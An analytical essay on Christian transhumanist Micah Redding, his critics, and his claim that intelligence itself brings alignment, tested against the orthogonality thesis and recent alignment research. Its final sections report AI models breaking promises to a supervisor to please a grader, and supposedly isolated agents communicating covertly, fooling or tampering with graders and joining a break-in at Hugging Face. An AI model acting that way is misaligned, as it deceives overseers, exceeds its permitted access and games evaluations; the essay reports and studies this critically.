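In his 2015 essay, Redding wrote that religious transhumanists tend to see advancing technology as "a religious imperative" that follows from the command to love one's neighbour. He compared transhumanist technologies to the printing press, which took on religious importance, along with literacy, because Protestant reformers wanted everyone to read scripture. He thought transhumanist technologies might do the same, and he imagined missionaries having their bodies frozen so they could preach to people in the future. The comparison explains how a technology can acquire a religious purpose, but it doesn't show that freezing bodies should have one.

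His most practical argument comes from *The Urgent Need for Christian Transhumanism*, a talk he probably gave in 2015. Redding borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's distinction between horizontal progress, which spreads existing things such as restaurants and bigger televisions to more people, and vertical progress, which creates something new. Redding said that it would take four Earths to give everyone an American lifestyle, so horizontal progress alone would end in disaster. He argued that the world therefore needs inventions. Nobody can produce creativity on demand, he said, but people can encourage it with attention and enthusiasm, and that requires many more people to care about the long-term future.

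Transhumanists already do, he went on, but a few of them drive others away by talking as if they wanted to be rid of humanity. Christians may retreat into fundamentalism as science changes the world around them. A bridge between the two groups, he argued, would help both and bring two billion people into the work.

This argument gives even an atheist a reason to want Christian transhumanism, which none of the biblical arguments can do. But it depends on winning over large numbers of Christians, and an association as small as the CTA was always going to struggle to persuade two billion of them.

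John Ellis criticized Christian transhumanists' view of mission in *Christian Transhumanists Want to Live Forever*, a PJ Media article about the 2018 conference. He conceded that they "aren't wrong for working toward human flourishing through technology", but he thought they were mistaken to believe that this is the main Christian task. He argued that Jesus came "to seek and to save the lost", so Christians' task is to call people to repent and believe, and their hope lies in a new heaven and a new earth. Ellis quoted Redding once, but he directed his criticism at the group.

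Redding's general answer is that the two tasks are one, because the new earth is this earth renewed. Ellis missed how Redding has described the association's mission. In comments that Peters reproduced, Redding listed three aims: to explain how science and technology fit God's purpose, to renew faith, and to argue for Christ's ethics in technology. These aims don't put machines first, but they don't mention repentance either, so Ellis could reasonably say that his objection stands.

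Winyard objected instead that there may be nothing in Redding's position to disagree with. He worked for years as an engineer, trying in small ways to improve the world, and never thought of himself as a transhumanist. If the word covers anyone who wants to use technology to improve human life, nearly everyone qualifies. Redding's definition is indeed that broad, which makes his position easy to defend but leaves open whether a Christian should accept the things that make transhumanism controversial.

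Peters is the most sympathetic of the outside readers. He calls Redding the "sparkplug" of the movement and understands him to treat transhumanism as a means to Christian mission, including growth in holiness, rather than an end. He shares Redding's view of human beings as "created co-creators", a phrase from the theologian Philip Hefner, and thinks an evangelical ought to find transhumanism attractive. His reservations are about transhumanism in general. He writes that evolution does not guarantee progress and that extinction is just as likely. He also thinks that transhumanists underestimate evil, and that no technical advance will stop people from using technology unjustly. Redding says little about sin in his talks. In 2017 he said that humanity had fallen short of its calling, but he moved immediately to how Christ restores it.

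### The debate since 2025

ISCAST, an Australian organisation that promotes conversation between Christians and scientists, has since published both sides of the debate in a discussion paper, *Humanity 2.0?* (2025). According to its foreword, the contributors "have not arrived at a consensus". Jonathan Gunnell, the CTA's vice president, wrote the chapter in favour. Peters and Winyard were among the advisers.

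Gunnell goes further than Redding in some ways, calling it an imperative for churches and transhumanists to converge, but he is also more careful. He contrasts a gospel of "sin management" with a gospel of the kingdom, which asks believers to change the world as well as be forgiven, and adds that the second does not minimise sin. He criticises the futurist Ray Kurzweil for going beyond what anyone can verify. He also doubts that a person could survive an upload to a computer, a clearer position than Redding took in his essay on Gnosticism, and cites the philosopher David Pearce, who has voiced similar doubts on Redding's podcast.

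Cannon made a bolder argument in *Postsecular Christian Transhumanism* (2026). An article had warned against "the desire to be like gods", and he replied that scripture commands that desire, citing Peter's hope that believers will become "partakers of divine nature". Redding had told his television interviewer that he did not want humans to become God. The two positions are compatible if theosis means sharing God's life without replacing God, but a critic who hears both men could understandably be confused.

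Pope Leo addressed transhumanism, AI and robotics in his first encyclical in May 2026. In *On the Magnificence of Humanity* (2026), a Christian transhumanist called the pope's approach pastoral and took from the encyclical the question of what these technologies will do for "the least among us".

Leithart's essay followed in June. He calls transhumanism "anti-humanist" and agrees with Christians who protest that human beings are limited creatures. But he also thinks transhumanists have perverted a hope that was originally Christian. Dante coined the word *transumanar* for passing beyond the human, as Redding had noted in 2015, and the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola imagined God telling Adam to shape his own nature. Leithart accepts that history and says the hope did not distort orthodox belief. Dante and Pico, however, both saw the power to rise as a gift of grace.

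Leithart was discussing transhumanism in general, but his view is closer to Redding's than Moore's is. Moore thinks a Christian transhumanist is a contradiction in terms, while Leithart thinks there have been some and would judge a new one by whether that person expects the transformation to come from God or from the laboratory. Redding would answer that God also works through laboratories.

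## What does he say about artificial intelligence, and does the argument hold?

Redding has mentioned artificial intelligence in essays and interviews since 2015, mostly in passing. His fullest statement is *Playing God* (Redding, 2024), an 18-minute talk to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, in which he argued that real intelligence seeks the good. This claim contradicts an idea behind much of the worry about advanced AI.

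### Shorter statements, 2015 to 2026

In an August 2015 essay for the technology magazine Motherboard, Redding wrote that "maybe" Christian computer scientists would take seriously "the responsibility of a creator to its creatures" and treat new AIs "not as monsters, but as beings deserving of love". He didn't explain how anyone would know whether a machine could benefit from love. The essay also quoted Benek, who wanted people to encourage autonomous AIs to take part in Christ's redemption of the world. Redding conceded that this might sound strange to the average churchgoer but didn't say whether he agreed with Benek.

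In his talk on the urgent need for Christian transhumanism, probably from the same year, Redding repeated David Deutsch's view that programmers can easily make systems that work things out but can't make a general intelligence, one that solves new problems creatively. Deutsch considered this a philosophical problem, not a technical one, because nobody understands how creativity works. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that equals or exceeds people across the full range of mental abilities. Developers have since built systems that can work on almost any subject, without first solving the philosophical problem. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) used ChatGPT and Claude to help derive several of the mathematical results in *Alignment by Socialization*.

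In *Can Christians Embrace Transhumanism on Their Own Terms?*, a Beatrice Institute interview posted on 3 November 2021, Redding talked more about AI already in use. According to the institute's notes, he said that social media algorithms control how people relate to one another, and that software developers don't understand what they are building. He proposed decentralising social media to make the algorithms "answerable to the people whose lives they affect". He also thought people should ask what a technology does to relationships instead of asking "how far is too far?"

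AI and Faith lists Redding as an adviser who joined in November 2023. He has also been a guest on its podcast. Its summary of that episode, *A Deep Dive into Transhumanism and the Christian Perspective*, mentions AI, new forms of life and how believers use AI in their religious practice, but gives no date and no detail of his views.

I found no statement by Redding from 2025 or 2026 on AI risk or on pausing or regulating AI development, though AI was among the topics for the association's October 2026 retreat.

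### The orthogonality thesis

The idea Redding attacked in *Playing God* is the orthogonality thesis, which got its name and standard form from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) set out the thesis that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, so an agent can be high on the intelligence axis wherever it falls on the goal axis. Bostrom's examples were AIs whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island, calculate digits of pi or make as many paperclips as possible. He thought it would be easier to build one of these than an AI with human values.

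In the usual version of the paperclip story, the machine becomes far more intelligent than people and turns the whole world, people included, into paperclips. It does this because it has no goal that would make it stop, not because it hates anyone.

The thesis is that advanced AIs could have bizarre goals, not that they will. But if Bostrom is right, developers can't rely on a machine becoming good just because it is intelligent. They have to give it good goals some other way, and the alignment problem is how to do that.

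### The talk, step by step

Redding spoke on 13 April 2024 in Provo, Utah, at a conference on the theme "The Glory of God Is Intelligence". The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *MTAConf 2024 Archives Now Available* (2024) lists existential risk and value alignment among the day's other topics.

Redding began with the old joke about theologians arguing over how many angels can dance on the head of a pin, and took it as a serious question about intelligence and matter. He pointed out that industries now depend on how much intelligence engineers can fit onto a piece of matter. If ancient theologians had asked modern questions, they might also have left useful answers.

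He then looked for the orthogonality thesis in religion. Hinduism's creator, preserver and destroyer seemed to him like intelligences with opposed goals, although he admitted that he knew Hinduism only superficially, from Wikipedia. In Catholic and Orthodox teaching, by contrast, the Father, Son and Spirit share every action, which suggested to Redding that "intelligence itself is alignment". This inference is weak because the unity of the Trinity concerns God and doesn't show how created minds behave.

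Redding took a better argument from the Orthodox theologian David Bentley Hart. He quoted Hart as writing that the better a rational will knows the good, and the freer it is from whatever distorts its reason, the more it will "long for and seek after the true good". Redding found the same idea at the end of the *Divine Comedy*, where Dante sees God, and love begins to turn his desire and will like a wheel.

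Satan is a problem for this view. In some accounts he ranked second only to God and still rebelled, which should be impossible if great intelligence brings goodness. Redding answered that Satan is "not a superintelligence at all" but something like a virus or a parasite. He cited N. T. Wright, who calls Satan a sub-personal force, and Dante, whose Satan is a monster trapped in ice that his own beating wings keep frozen. He also quoted the Catholic thinker René Girard's claim that Satan "has no real being" and exists as a parasite on humankind. Redding called this a kind of consensus answer. That overstates the agreement, since many Christians have taught that Satan is a fallen angel with a powerful mind.

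Redding put the idea in modern terms using Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), which explains evolution through genes instead of whole organisms. Most of an animal's genes reach the next generation only if the animal reproduces. They share what Redding called a "path to the future", so over many generations they come to work together. A parasite's genes pass from host to host by another route, so they gain nothing from the host's reproduction, and their interests eventually conflict with those of the host's genes.

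Dawkins also introduced the word "meme" in that book, and Redding used Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* to apply the same distinction to ideas. As Redding paraphrased Deutsch, an idea can spread in only two ways. It can appeal to people's reason by being useful, true, beautiful or good, or it can disable their judgement. Ideas that spread in the same way support one another. Redding has used memes to reinterpret theology elsewhere. In "Spirituality and Superorganisms", according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, he suggested that ancient talk of demons and "principalities and powers" was an early attempt to understand forces such as ideologies, which live in and through people.

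He concluded in *Playing God* that the two sorts of ideas struggle against each other in every mind, so alignment ultimately happens among the ideas. He argued that drives programmers hard-code into an AI "will just be mutated away over a few generations", and that people should instead bring AIs into "relationships of reason and communication and love and trust".

The conclusion is hard to reconcile with the first half of the talk. If intelligence itself is alignment, a sufficiently intelligent AI shouldn't need good company. Redding could reply that parasitic ideas may corrupt a mind before it matures. But then he would share the worry of people who work on alignment, that a capable system may turn out badly unless someone prevents it.

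### Would the paperclip maker change its mind?

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied to two philosophers who thought that a superintelligent AI would reason its way to better goals. In his example, the paperclip maker considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing goals is the number of paperclips, and switching would mean fewer of them, so it doesn't switch. More intelligence makes it better at the calculation but gives it no reason to use a different standard.

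Redding's argument works only if the machine would see that killing people for paperclips is wrong and stop wanting to do it. According to Häggström, that would happen only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them acts on them. He called this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He was sceptical of it but did not rule it out, and he conceded that most of his reasoning about the paperclip maker would fail if it were true.

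Hart's theology, as Redding quotes it, meets all three conditions. The good is God, reason can know it, and knowing it brings a desire for it. Redding's optimism about machines therefore rests on a serious theory. Häggström describes something close to Dante's picture of all beings converging on one point. He imagined an AI's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the AI revises it. The goal could settle almost anywhere under the orthogonality thesis, but in only one place under the Tall Order. An atheist has little reason to accept Hart's premises, though, and Redding did not argue for them in the talk.

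Someone who accepts these claims can still accept Bostrom's thesis. By "intelligence" Bostrom meant roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers include more in it. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Bostrom likewise allowed that there might be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. An AI could be a superb planner and still lack whatever it takes to understand those facts.

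The main flaw in Redding's argument is that Hart and Bostrom are using different concepts. Hart wrote about the "rational will", and Redding restated the claim as one about intelligence. A machine that turned people into paperclips would be badly lacking in reason in Hart's sense, but it could still be extremely intelligent in Bostrom's, and people would have the same cause to fear it.

Redding could fairly class the paperclip maker with Dante's Satan, whom he described as caught in a "mindless, self-destructive, infinite loop". But refusing to call the machine a superintelligence wouldn't make it safer, since viruses kill people without any intelligence.

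The theory of memes doesn't fix this problem in the argument either. Redding grouped truth, usefulness and goodness together, but an idea can spread because it is true and useful without being good. A working recipe for poison is one example. The paperclip maker could likewise use many true and useful ideas without being good.

### Do trained models evolve as memes do?

Redding's practical advice doesn't depend on Hart, and recent research gives it more support. Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, a form of selection in which a model produces many answers, an automated grader scores them, and training makes the kinds that scored well more likely.

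Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that post-training obeys the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that can be measured from the answers alone, the equation reduces to ΔT = Cov(ω, s). Here ΔT is the change in the trait's average level after one training step, s is how much of the trait an answer has, and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The covariance, Cov, is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability, so a trait can spread even if the grader doesn't check for it.

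They tested this on a small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions containing a hint from another person. The grader rewarded only correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method, borrowed from population genetics. Beam's developers predicted how each behaviour would change during reinforcement learning from how common it was beforehand and how much the reward favoured it.

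This differs somewhat from what Deutsch described. A meme survives when one mind passes it to another, while a trait in training survives by scoring well with a grader that developers chose. A built-in rule weakens when training rewards breaking it, or something that tends to go with breaking it, and not through steady random mutation.

Redding's idea of a "path to the future" fits AI training better than his remark about mutation does. Behaviour survives training if the grader rewards it, so honest behaviour and behaviour that merely pleases the grader both survive as long as the grader can't tell them apart.

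Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They then trained copies on invented documents, which taught some that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and taught others the reverse. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest but could finish the task only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

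These results count against the claim that intelligence is alignment. Further training made the model more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded, even when it acknowledged in its reasoning that this conflicted with its developers' wishes. But the results also support Redding's view that an AI's surroundings matter a great deal, since the same late version mostly kept its promise when it believed that honesty was rewarded.

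Ideas can spread between AIs more like memes when the AIs can communicate. Brennan and colleagues describe a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents, each supposedly isolated, found a shared software registry and turned it into a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators found that much of the activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grader. They also found refusals, restraint and help that didn't benefit the helper. Redding would recognise both sorts of memes there, although the incident doesn't show where either kind of behaviour came from.

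### Should good conduct be learned or built in?

Brennan and colleagues also used a mathematical model to test something close to Redding's choice between hard-coding and relationships. An agent in the model must often choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct, and the environment copies only the agents that made the rewarded choice. An agent with fixed weights for the two goals breaks the rule more often as the task becomes more valuable, even in situations where people never reward breaking it. An agent that learns from human rewards eventually matches the balance people want. The researchers call this learning "socialization", and their finding is the best support for Redding's advice in recent work.

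The same model contradicts his reason for giving it. Later training can wear away learned conduct. If an idealised learner with a perfect memory has had 100 lessons in obeying a rule, it takes about 100 contrary lessons to reverse its general tendency. But by Brennan and colleagues' formula, the square root of 2 × 100 × log 2, there is an even chance of a first violation within about 12. Small neural networks that learned only from their latest experience broke the rule more than 97% of the time after an average of 3.5 contrary lessons in each situation. An absolute prohibition stays in place whatever happens later, so experience can't correct it if it was a mistake. Brennan and colleagues recommend building in a prohibition where designers are sure of the rule, and relying on learning where they aren't.

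They also point out that socialization works just as well in a bad environment. Redding partly anticipates this by asking people to choose which memes they support. However, none of these results comes from a full-sized language model, and Brennan and colleagues only propose an experiment that would test one.

Redding's best reply is to give up the claim about all possible minds and defend a narrower one about the AIs people are building. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) separates two versions of Bostrom's thesis. The strong version holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in any environment. The weak version holds only that almost any such pair can go together in at least one environment. Redding can accept the weak version and still argue that an AI growing up among reasonable, trustworthy people is unlikely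 to end up wanting only paperclips.

Redding could also draw on Heylighen, who argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models because they absorb human values along with knowledge when they learn from human writing. Heylighen adds that any intelligence needs values to pick out what is relevant, because without them it would face more possibilities than any computer could check. This gives Redding a link between intelligence and values that an atheist could accept. It doesn't support Redding's 2015 hope that AIs might be beings deserving of love, since Heylighen also argues that language models lack the vulnerable bodies that feeling requires.

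The o3 results also limit this reply. That model had learned from human writing too, and it still broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted it to. Absorbing human values evidently doesn't ensure that a model will act on them, so the reply depends heavily on what Redding's "relationships of reason and communication and love and trust" would involve in practice. Brennan and colleagues recommend that people continue to control which AI agents get copied, even once the agents are in use, so that good conduct is what spreads. Redding named no training method in his talk, and it is unclear whether he would accept that much supervision as a relationship of trust.
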